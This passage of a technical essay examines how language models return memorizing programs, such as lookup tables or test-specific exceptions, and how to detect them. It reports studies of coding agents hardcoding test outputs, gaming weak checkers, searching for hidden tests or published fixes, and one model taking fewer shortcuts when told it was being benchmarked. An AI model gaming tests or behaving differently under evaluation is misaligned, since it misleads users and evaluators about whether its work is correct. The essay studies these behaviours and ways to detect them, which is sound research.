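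In a test on 197 bugs, with 1,290 patches in total and one correct patch per bug, this method ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs. Shibboleth, an earlier tool, did so for 85. Yang and colleagues also used the score to label 2,147 patches, accepting those with a positive score. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) later retested the method on patches from repair tools that were all run under the same conditions. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct.

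| Patches | Precision | Correct patches accepted | Overfitting patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' set | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Ten traditional repair tools | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| RepairLLaMA, a language model | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The precision of 0.90 depends heavily on how many of the patches were correct to begin with. The three figures in the first row are consistent only if about 82 percent were correct, so accepting every patch would have given a precision of 0.82. Only 16 percent of the traditional tools' patches were correct. With that mix, the method's precision would have fallen to 0.28 even if it had accepted the same shares of correct and incorrect patches as before. It did worse on both, and its precision of 0.17 was barely better than accepting patches at random.

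Williams and colleagues also counted how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one. For 32 of 45 bugs (71 percent), reading patches in random order until the chance of having seen a correct one reached 95 percent took no more effort than using the entropy method.

The method rejected only 23 percent of RepairLLaMA's overfitting patches. Williams and colleagues suggest that patches written by language models look more natural than those from older tools. If so, likelihood is least useful on code that a language model wrote, because the model that wrote the code and the model that scores it assign high probability to similar code.

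Yang and colleagues warn against equating predictable code with correct code. Models are trained on code that contains bugs. They also score code one token at a time, so they may assign a higher probability to a subtly wrong version spread over several readable lines than to a correct but cryptic single line.

Another approach uses a model to classify patches directly, rather than as a prior over programs. *PatchZero* (2023) gives the model the bug, the patch and some labeled patches, then compares the probabilities of the answers "correct" and "wrong". In Williams and colleagues' test, the paper's tool, LLM4PatchCorrect, rejected 87 percent of the traditional tools' overfitting patches but accepted only 45 percent of the correct ones. Its precision was 0.40.

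### Sampling programs and testing them on held-out examples

A language model's prior may be good enough to propose the right program even when it is too weak to pick it. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to propose programs. The method splits 200 random examples into two halves and shows the model one half. The model writes up to five Python programs, and the method returns the one with the fewest errors on the other half.

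This removes most of the danger from copying. A table of the first hundred answers may be very probable given the prompt, but the method discards it because it has no output for new inputs. A table that guesses on unknown inputs would be right about half the time, since every task has equal numbers of yes and no answers.

Most of the 13 tasks had inputs of 100 symbols. In the parity tasks, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 new inputs for GPT-5-Thinking, the best model tested. The last column shows the same model's accuracy when it had all 200 examples and could run code, but labeled the new inputs directly instead of returning a program.

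| Task | Programs, model can't run code | Programs, model can run code | Direct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Parity of ten hidden bits | 50.4 | 100 | 79 |
| Palindromes | 50.0 | 100 | 91 |
| Balanced brackets | 79.9 | 100 | 59 |
| Prime numbers | 52.9 | 100 | 62 |
| Numbers that are prime after adding 47 | 64.0 | 80.6 | 56 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 50.2 | 50.1 | 46 |

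The model that could run code reached 100 percent on ten of the 13 tasks, while small models trained on the same 200 examples mostly stayed near 50 percent. The prior alone explains little of this success, since without running code the model solved only the simplest parity task. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and nothing in ordinary code makes one choice more likely than another, so the model had to work out the positions from the examples.

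A short program can still be hard to find, as in the hash task. Python has a built-in routine for SHA-256, so the target program takes only a few lines. But SHA-256's outputs look random, so the examples don't indicate which function produced them. The model never proposed the right program, though testing it on the held-out half of the examples would have confirmed it immediately.

Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the probability m that a proposal has an error of at most e. With k proposals, v held-out examples and a total risk d, the returned program's error is at most

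e + 2 · √(ln(4k/d) / (2v)),

provided that k is at least ln(d/2) / ln(1 − m). For d = 0.05, five proposals are enough only if m is at least 52 percent. If one proposal in a hundred is good, the theorem requires 368. With five proposals and 100 held-out examples, the second term is 0.35, which is a weak limit. The Occam bound does better when the chosen program makes no mistakes on the held-out half. The five candidates are fixed before the method looks at those examples, so each can have a weight of 1/5, and the error is at most (ln 5 + ln 20)/100, or 4.6 percent.

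### When there are only a few examples

A spreadsheet user who gives two examples has no large held-out set for testing a program. Li and Ellis found that pretrained models did poorly at programming by example but improved a great deal with further training on suitable tasks. They had a model invent programs and inputs similar to a small set of seed tasks, ran the programs to get the outputs, and trained a code model to recover each program from its examples. To solve a new task, this model writes many programs, and the system randomly returns one that fits the user's examples.

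On a difficult set of text-editing tasks, their largest model got every held-out output right on 82 percent of tasks, compared with 33 percent for Flash Fill in Excel. It wrote at least one correct program for 88 percent of tasks, so on 6 percent it wrote a correct program but returned a wrong one that also fit the examples. Better ranking could fix those cases. The remaining 12 percent of tasks, for which it wrote no correct program, needed better proposals.

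The gains depended on how closely the training tasks resembled the test tasks. A smaller model solved 76 percent of the test tasks when its seed tasks came from the same collection, and 59 percent when they came from an easier one. *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics* (2025), which applies the approach to the sound changes that turn older words into newer ones, also finds that it helps to match the training tasks to the test.

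In one of Li and Ellis's tasks, the user wants "New York" from "NY", "California" from "CA" and "Alaska" from "AK". The model wrote a lookup table that also included "Alabama" for "AL", which was not among the examples. This table is the right program, but counting tokens would penalize it heavily. Lists of American states are common in code, so a code model would likely assign most of the rows a high probability.

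*PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025) tested models on rearranging tables. GPT-4o, now an old model, produced 79.7 percent of the output correctly without extra help, compared with 57.1 percent for Foofah and 47.3 percent for PROSE, two systems that search a restricted language. Giving GPT-4o a list of useful operations and letting it retry after a mismatch with the example raised its score to 82.7 percent. It still often failed when the example was ambiguous, because a wrong rule that fits the example doesn't trigger a retry.

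### The KL penalty as a prior

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's probabilities by rewarding programs that pass tests. Some training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let π₀(p) be the probability that the pretrained model writes program p, π(p) the probability under the model in training, and r(p) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

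average reward − b · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) over the programs that the new model writes, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(p) = π₀(p) · exp(r(p)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes b ln Z − b · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, since a KL divergence is never negative.

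This has the same form as a prior multiplied by evidence. If passing programs get a reward of 1 and failing programs get 0, training multiplies each passing program's probability by the same factor. Suppose the pretrained model writes the intended rule 1 percent of the time, a lookup table 0.5 percent of the time, and a failing program otherwise.

| b | Rule | Lookup table | Failing program |
|---|---|---|---|
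| No training | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.2 | 46.2% | 23.1% | 30.7% |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Approaching 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

As b shrinks, failing programs disappear, but the rule stays twice as likely as the table. The penalty also preserves a bad prior. If the tests are in the prompt and the task is hard, the pretrained model may be a thousand times more likely to copy the answers than to write the rule, and the best policy keeps that ratio.

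A small b also magnifies small differences in reward. If the table passes all ten tests and gets a reward of 1, while a nearly correct rule passes nine and gets 0.9, training multiplies the odds in favor of the table by exp(0.1/b). This factor is about 2.7 when b is 0.1 and about 22,000 when b is 0.01. The larger factor is equivalent to 14.4 bits, which can outweigh a considerable difference in description length.

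At b = 0, the objective no longer includes the prior, so it treats the rule and the table the same. Training recipes differ on whether to keep the penalty. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, includes it. DAPO, an open recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, removes it because a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. The pretrained model still has some influence without the penalty, since training can only reward programs that the model writes. If early samples contain many tables and no rules, the tables get all the reward.

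## How often trained language models return memorizing programs

In RLVR, a model writes several answers to the same task, an automatic checker gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes the higher-reward answers more likely. For code, the checker usually runs tests, so a lookup table gets the same reward as a rule that passes the same tests.

GRPO, for example, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model writes eight programs for the column of initials, and the tests cover only Lovelace and Turing. Two are R1, one is T, and the other five fail. If passing earns a reward of 1, the group average is 0.375. R1 and T both score 0.625 above it, so training favors them equally. If only T passes, it scores 0.875 above the average, and training favors it alone. The reward can separate R1 from T only if the checker also tests the programs on names that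 the model hasn't seen.

### Trains with new names

Helff and colleagues measured how often models exploit this on 1,000 versions of Michalski's trains problem, at 20 levels of difficulty. In each prompt, the model is given facts about some trains and their labels, and is asked for a short rule that captures the underlying pattern. A checker that only compares labels also accepts a list of the eastbound trains in place of a rule.

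To catch such lists, they tested each answer again on a copy of the task with new names. For example, `train0` becomes `t1` and its car `car0` becomes `c1`, while colors and lengths stay the same. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" still works on the copy, but the fact `eastbound(train0)` fails because the copy has no train of that name. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one. The check needs only the model's answer, so it also works on closed models.

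Some shortcuts were plain lists of trains. Others looked like rules, such as this one from GPT-5:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).`

The semicolons mean "or". Each car belongs to one train, so naming the car identifies the train. Helff and colleagues suspect that training rewards hiding the list, but the model may write the list as a rule only because the prompt asks for one. The renaming check detects both versions, but it would miss a memorizing program that describes each eastbound train's cars in detail instead of naming them.

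### Which models listed the trains

GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. (The paper's table gives totals of 83 instead of 84, 41 instead of 40, and 459 instead of 458.) GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, produced 368 of all the shortcuts, but the other models' shortcuts were also concentrated in the harder levels, with only 4 of about 130 in the easier ones.

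A model can have a low count because it rarely produces an answer that passes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a program as cheating if it contains values copied from the visible tests, and divides the number of cheating programs by the number that pass those tests. The last column below applies the same idea to the 250 tasks in the five hardest levels. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Tasks with a correct rule | Tasks with a shortcut | Shortcuts among accepted answers |
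|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3 | 74 | 96 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 3 | about 60 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that only compared labels would have misranked these models, putting GPT-5 Nano first on the hardest tasks with about 77 percent, ahead of GPT-5 with 50 percent.

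Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The eight models they classify as trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. But three of the eight RLVR entries also produced none: GPT-5 mini at low effort and two Olmo 3 models. Helff and colleagues also presumed which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR. A comparison within the Olmo family is more informative because its training is public. Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, produced 13 in 1,000 tasks, a small number on which to base a trend.

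The best evidence that RLVR can cause shortcuts comes from two training runs of about 500 steps, both starting from the same Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. The runs differed only in the checker used for training. The first run's checker compared labels on the original task, and the second run's used the renamed copy. In the first run, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward on the original tasks kept rising while the reward on the renamed tasks leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

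This shows that a weak checker is enough to produce the behavior in one model on one kind of task. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single domain and that larger models might develop differently in training. The train tasks also make memorizing unusually easy, since the prompt contains every label the answer has to reproduce.

### Integer sequences without lookup tables

*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) asks models for Python programs instead of logical rules. The benchmark has 1,000 sequences from the OEIS, half labeled easy and half hard. Within each group, half are among the oldest entries and half are recent ones that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The prompt gives a sequence's name and comments, and the program has to compute any requested term within a time limit.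 Since the prompt doesn't include the terms, a model has to recall them or work them out before it can write a program that stores them in a lookup table.

The prompt also says that a program with a lookup table will fail, and that this rule covers hardcoding any value that could be computed. To enforce the rule, the benchmark uses GPT-4o as a judge to read each program and flag tables. A flagged program scores zero even if its outputs are right. One of the researchers labeled programs without seeing the judge's decisions, and the two initially agreed on 86 percent of them. After the researchers added six labeled examples to the judge's prompt, agreement rose to 95 percent on a fresh set.

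The table shows the percentage of programs that the judge flagged. Later versions of the paper added GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with results only for the recent sequences.

| Model | Easy, recent | Hard, recent | Hard, oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 22.0 | |
| o3 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 22.0 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 17.6 | 37.2 |
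| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | 37.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 66.7 | 73.2 |

When a judge disagrees with a person on one program in twenty, a rate of 2 or 3 percent could be mostly error, but rates of 22 and 67 percent are far too high to be mostly error.

The judge flagged more programs for the oldest hard sequences than for the recent ones for 19 of the 21 models tested on both. Models have probably seen the terms of famous sequences many times, so a table is easier to write. Some of these sequences, such as the Ramsey numbers, also have no practical algorithm. Ruling out a single candidate for one Ramsey number took "a massive computer search", according to an OEIS comment. A table may be the only program that can return such terms in four seconds, so some of the flagged programs may be the best that anyone could write. O'Malley and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as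 a lookup table is partly subjective.

GPT-5's rate was zero even though it got every tested term right for only 4.4 percent of the hard sequences. When it failed, it evidently submitted programs that were wrong or too slow rather than tables.

### Training, difficulty and instructions

The two studies report different results for GPT-4o. It never listed the trains in 1,000 train tasks, but the judge flagged its programs for 17.6 percent of the recent hard sequences. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Llama models, which O'Malley and colleagues also group with the non-reasoning models, wrote many tables too. So a model can return a memorizing program without reasoning training, and the finding that only RLVR models take shortcuts doesn't extend beyond the train tasks.

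RLVR doesn't inevitably lead models to return memorizing programs. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts in 1,000 train tasks, and the judge flagged none of its programs for 500 recent sequences as lookup tables. Newer reasoning models weren't always better than older ones. On the recent hard sequences, the judge flagged o3 more often than o1 (12.0 percent versus 9.2 percent) and o4-mini more often than o3-mini (14.0 percent versus 8.4 percent).

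In both studies, memorizing becomes more frequent as tasks get harder. That makes sense if a model outputs a table when it can't find a rule. This could also explain why GPT-4o didn't list the trains. A model that answers without much reasoning may never detect that its rule is wrong, and so never switch to a table. Similarly, GPT-5 mini at low effort failed on 92 percent of the hardest tasks without a single shortcut. Neither study tests this explanation.

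*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in coding and other settings where they could meet a task's literal requirements without achieving its purpose. Every model sometimes did this, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate.

Models continue to use test cases after a prompt tells them not to. The integer-sequence benchmark always includes its warning, so it can't be used to measure how many lookup tables the warning prevented. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) varied the instructions, using 148 hard programming tasks and five fairly small models. Without the tests in the prompt, the models' first attempts passed 15.5 to 24.4 percent of the time. With all the tests in the prompt, this rose to 37.2 to 54.7 percent, including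 when the prompt forbade using them. These figures don't measure how often the models wrote lookup tables, and a test can legitimately clarify a vague description.

Telling the model not to cheat had more effect on some newer models. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them, and on 20 percent when the prompt told it not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell only from 45 to 37.5 percent.

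### Training on leaky tests

Weak tests don't always lead to lookup tables. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the widely used MBPP collection. In one version of the training, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and in the other it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty.

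Of the programs that the original tests rewarded, 8.8 percent failed the larger test set. Zhang examined all 2,821 and confirmed that 48 percent were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. About 4 percent of the rewarded programs were therefore wrong, but they looked like honest attempts, and a search for signs of cheating found none. The 55 wrong programs with the most persistent error were all different, so the model did not appear to be repeating a learned trick.

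This model returned programs like R2 in the column-of-initials example, not like T. It also made the same mistakes before training. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over the 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. On new tasks, the model trained on the weaker tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the one trained on the stronger tests.

This result is reassuring for small models and short training runs, but Zhang doesn't extend it further. With the trains, by contrast, shortcuts took over in the second half of training. The Olmo model was larger, and its prompt always contained a complete list of answers that would earn the full reward. Either difference could matter, and no experiment here tests them separately.

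The study gives a way to find weak tests before training that takes little compute. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On tasks where the model wrote such a program, 46 percent of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger set, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks. Weak tests are common enough to make this check worthwhile, since Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

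### Models in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports cheating during training. Another Claude model, used as a classifier, read samples from every training step and flagged attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. In a large set of coding environments, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Attempts were much more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the classifier flagged 20 to 28 percent of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end.

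The 0.06 percent figure is not a rate of memorizing. It wouldn't include a table built from tests shown in the task, because such a table takes nothing from outside. The gap between attempts and rewards is still relevant, since RLVR reinforces only the attempts that succeed.

Outside researchers found similar attempts in other companies' models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave frontier models hard, unseen problems in software repositories secured against cheating. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the published fix, recovered deleted files, or looked through the computer for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as the tables and train lists were. The study didn't include GPT models.

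Low rates on the newest models call for some caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into shortcuts. It took them in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In one environment, though, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the findings hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 can recognize as a test will understate how often it takes shortcuts in ordinary work.

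## Testing submitted code for signs of memorization

The renaming check suits tasks like the train problems, where changing the names doesn't change the right answer. A reviewer of ordinary code has the program, its tests, the task description and perhaps a reference solution. Four measurements of these can suggest that a program stores its answers.

Suppose the tests expect "AL" for Ada Lovelace, "AT" for Alan Turing, "LB" for Ludwig van Beethoven and "CS" for Claude Shannon. In Python, the rule R1 and a four-row version of the table T could look like this:

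- R1: `"".join(c for c in name if c.isupper())`
- T: `{"Ada Lovelace": "AL", "Alan Turing": "AT", "Ludwig van Beethoven": "LB", "Claude Shannon": "CS"}[name]`

| Signal | R1 | T | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literals that also appear in the tests | 0 of 1 | 8 of 8 | in use, accuracy unknown |
| Length divided by the reference solution's | 1.5 | 4.0 | only proposed |
| Characters added per extra test | 0 | 27 | only proposed |
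| Bits under a model that has not seen the tests | 25 | 112 | tested on faulty patches, not on lookup tables |

### Literals shared with the tests

A reviewer can start by listing the literals in the program and in the tests, meaning the numbers and strings written directly in the source code, and then look at every literal that appears in both lists. R1 contains only the empty string, which these tests don't use. T contains four names and four answers, all of which are in the tests.

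The percentage alone is a poor guide, so someone has to judge each match. For example, if a programmer adds a test for an empty name, the only literal in R1 becomes a match and R1's percentage jumps from 0 to 100.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this check as part of a wider audit of programs that passed a benchmark's tests. A language model agent extracts the literals from the submitted change, finds those that also appear in the tests, and judges whether each match is suspicious. The agent is instructed to treat 0, the empty string and standard error messages as usually harmless, and to treat checksums, exact expected outputs and values specific to one test as suspicious unless the task description requires them.

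When an agent in TestJack finds a suspicious literal, it writes a new test for the behavior that the literal puts in doubt, and a second agent checks whether the task description requires that behavior. TestJack refutes a submission only if the submission fails such a test and the reference solution passes it.

The audit covered 4,487 passing submissions from frontier models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them (34 percent). Yao and colleagues do not separate hardcoding (writing an answer into the code instead of computing it) from ordinary errors, so the 34 percent is not a rate of memorization. They also do not report how often a matching literal led to a refutation, so the accuracy of the literal check is unknown.

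Yao and colleagues' worked examples include both kinds. In a music server task, the submission made an ordinary omission by never creating a database column that the new feature needed. The only graded test checked whether the program could find image files. On a cookie-handling task, 24 of 42 passing submissions failed the new tests, and the defects they describe are also ordinary mistakes.

A submission for a library catalog task comes closer to hardcoding. The program had to move readers' notes and count those it couldn't move because of a conflict. The official test contained one conflict, and the submission always reported one failure, regardless of how many occurred. A check for literals could easily miss this, since the number 1 appears in almost every program. It took tests with several conflicts to expose the error. Yao and colleagues still don't regard the literal as proof of deliberate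 gaming, because the task description had mentioned "one failure".

Some programs game a test without storing any answer. One test required a compressed file to be smaller than another, and one submission met this requirement by cutting off the end of the file, which left it unreadable.

### Where literals mislead

A program can return a constant in place of a real computation even when that constant matches nothing in the tests. Adikari and Herath (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, gave three inexpensive models 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles with numerical answers. They instructed the models not to insert known answers, but 1,843 of the 7,593 methods the models wrote returned a literal. Of these, 1,280 were bare constants, 246 overrode a real computation, and 317 were labeled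 as placeholders in a comment.

Only 92 of the 1,843 literals (5 percent) matched the published answer, so comparing the literals with the correct answers would have missed the rest. The models had evidently remembered some answers to the early, much-discussed problems and made up the others.

Another 792 methods, all from one model under one prompt, ran the problem's number through a fixed series of multiplications and bit operations. This produced a different plausible-looking number for each problem, so the code contained no stored answer to find. Adikari and Herath found only two signs of the trick: the methods ran about a thousand times faster than genuine attempts, and none of the 792 answers was correct.

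Most of these methods produce wrong answers, which fail their tests, so someone who judges only passing programs would never see them. But a passing program could hide its answers in a similar way. In Python, for example, `chr(65) + chr(76)` produces "AL" without containing that string. A program can also read the expected outputs from the test file when it runs, and then the only suspicious literal is the file's name.

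Tracing each output back to the input can catch disguised constants. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues used this approach in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) to check agents that reproduced the results of 48 social-science papers. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the published numbers. A language model then checked their code for statistical results written as literals rather than computed from the data.

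It rated 293 of 335 runs as clean and 42 (12.5 percent) as not clean. Those 42 range from minor to severe, so the total is not a count of proven hardcoding. On a scale where 5 is best, the reproductions in clean runs averaged 3.03 and the others 2.55, so the suspicious constants don't seem to have improved the scores. That makes sense if the agents were guessing. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents could see the published results and often copied them.

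### Length and growth

The second signal is the program's length divided by the length of a reference solution. Suppose the task's author wrote `re.sub("[^A-Z]", "", name)`, which has 26 characters. R1 has 39, so its ratio is 1.5. T has 103, so its ratio is 4.0.

This ratio works only with enough tests. With only Lovelace and Turing, T has 49 characters and a ratio of 1.9, close to R1's. With one name, T is shorter than R1.

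The ratio also misses small amounts of memorization in a long program. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) checked coding agents' solutions to competition problems for hardcoding and found only two cases, both from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, found that it failed one visible test, and added an exact-match exception for that test. The exception would barely change the program's length, but comparing literals should find it.

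No one seems to have directly tested how well the ratio separates tables from rules. In a loosely related result, Kohler and colleagues report that runs with more generated code tended to reproduce the papers slightly less accurately (rank correlation −0.25). But a difficult paper could cause both the longer code and the worse results, and this comparison doesn't involve hardcoding.

The third signal is that the program gets longer as tests are added. A reviewer can check for this by giving the model that wrote the program half of the tests, then all of them, and comparing the lengths of the two programs. When the tests go from two names to four, T grows from 49 characters to 103, or 27 per added test, while R1 stays at 39. The comparison needs several repeats, because a language model's programs also vary in length when the tests stay the same.

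Growth in program length is harder to measure than the ratio because measuring it requires access to the model and the original prompt. A correct program can also grow. If an added test contains a hyphenated name, for example, the program may need a new condition. Length that keeps rising as more tests of the same kind are added is therefore stronger evidence of memorization than a single increase.

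### Likelihood without the tests

For the fourth signal, a language model scores the program using a prompt that leaves out the tests, so the model can't copy a table's rows from them. With the invented figures used earlier, R1 takes 25 bits and the four-row table T takes 112. If the prompt included the tests, R1 would take 15 bits and T would take 16.

Leaving the tests out of the prompt may not be enough. If a benchmark's tests have been online for years, the scoring model may have been trained on them and so predict the stored answers easily.

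The closest evidence is a program-repair test by Yang and colleagues, which covered faulty patches in general rather than lookup tables. Their likelihood score rejected 62 percent of the wrong patches and 24 percent of the correct ones. On the same patches, Panther, a machine-learning tool built for this purpose, rejected 70 percent of the wrong ones and the same share of the correct ones. A later retest of the likelihood score was much less favorable.

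### Tables and constants that belong in the program

A correct table of dialing codes shows several signs of memorization. Some of its literals match the tests, it grows until it includes every country, and it takes many bits to encode unless the scoring model has learned the codes. The length ratio is more useful here because the reference solution is also a table, so the ratio stays near 1.

Counting the literals that don't match the tests also helps. Suppose a table of 200 countries passes tests on five of them. Only 10 of its 400 literals appear in the tests, whereas a table copied from the tests would contain just those 10.

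The task description is the first place to check for the source of a single constant. If it specifies a tax rate or the wording of an error message, both the program and the tests have to contain it. Constants can also come from outside the task, like the number of days in a week. A constant in the program deserves more attention if it otherwise appears only in the tests and the program uses it to recognize one particular input.

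### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms if hardcoding is rare. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 passing programs contain hardcoded answers, and a signal flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 hardcoded programs and 490 of the other 9,800, so only about 27 percent of its 670 flags are correct.

In general, if b is the share of hardcoded programs, d the share of those that the signal detects and f its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

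b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

The table shows how much this depends on each number, again for 10,000 programs.

| Detected | False alarm rate | Hardcoded programs | Right flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 90% | 5% | 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 180 | 49 | 79% |
| 62% | 24% | 2% | 124 | 2,352 | 5% |

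The last row uses the rates from Yang and colleagues' test, on the assumption that likelihood detects hardcoding as well as it detects other faults. A reviewer would have to read about 20 flagged programs to find one hardcoded answer.

Real rates of hardcoding vary about this much. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with most of their tests. On the 145 clear problems, the agents hardcoded test cases in 0 to 2.1 percent of submissions. On the other nine, whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task, they did so in 22 to 44 percent. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. If many programs for one task are suspicious, it is worth checking whether its tests are fair before blaming the programs.

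The signals in this procedure tend to produce errors on the same programs, because a legitimate program with a long table can trigger several of them together. Requiring two signals therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a second signal with the same rates would keep 162 of the 180 correct flags and only about 24 of the 490 false ones, so 87 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

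False alarm rates well below 5 percent are possible. When GPT-5 judged the code for the clear problems, it wrongly flagged one sound solution, apparently because the code contained an adjustable parameter. Gabor and colleagues knew of no case of memorization that GPT-5 missed on these problems, but people fully reviewed only the programs that one of the automatic checks had flagged.

### Confirming a flag

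Running a program on inputs that its tests don't contain can confirm a suspicion of memorization. This provides different evidence from reading the source code, and it takes little effort if a reference solution can supply the right outputs. T fails on every new name, while a complete table of dialing codes passes for every country.

A single failed test is not enough to show that a program memorized the examples. Gabor and colleagues held back some tests from the agents. On the clear problems, their percentages imply that nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two of them had hardcoded test cases, three relied on a shortcut that worked for many inputs, and four were honest attempts. Each honest attempt failed just one hidden test, typically because it was too slow or missed an unusual case. Counting the failures and checking what the failed inputs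 have in common can therefore help distinguish memorization from honest mistakes.

Passing the hidden tests doesn't prove that a program works in general either. Three of Claude Code's submissions used shortcuts that passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. New inputs are more informative if they differ from the old ones in ways that should change the output.

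Linghu and Wang (2026) show why testing submitted code matters even when experts read it. In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, they asked an agent to write programs that solve equations describing heat, waves and similar processes. Designers of such tasks often choose the solution first and compute the task's data from it, so the agent can work backward from the data to the solution's exact formula. Of the 1,162 programs that passed, 125 returned that formula's values instead of solving the equation.

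Comparing literals wouldn't catch this, since the formula isn't in the tests. Checking code length might not either, since evaluating a formula may well take less code than solving an equation. The programs were detected because their relative errors were below 10^−14, far smaller than those of any program that solved the equation by approximation.

Some other programs were too complicated to classify by reading. Two experts agreed that 42 of 90 such programs were illegitimate and disagreed on 47 of the other 48. Linghu and Wang then ran all 90 on a changed version of the problem, which a program tied to the old answer cannot solve. None of the 90 returned an answer tied to the original task, although 28 worked only on problems that shared some structure with it. The same test had correctly classified 45 programs whose type was already known.

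### Review or training penalty

A signal that is right 27 percent of the time is still useful for choosing which programs to review. At ten minutes per program, reviewing the 670 flagged programs takes about 112 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000, and can uncover 180 of the 200 hardcoded programs. The reviewer clears the 490 honest programs that were flagged, so they are not penalized.

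Using the same signal as a training penalty would lower the reward of those 490 legitimate programs, nearly three for every hardcoded program it caught. The 20 hardcoded programs it missed would keep their full reward. Training against a signal can also make it less reliable, because the model may learn to write memorizing programs that the signal doesn't detect.

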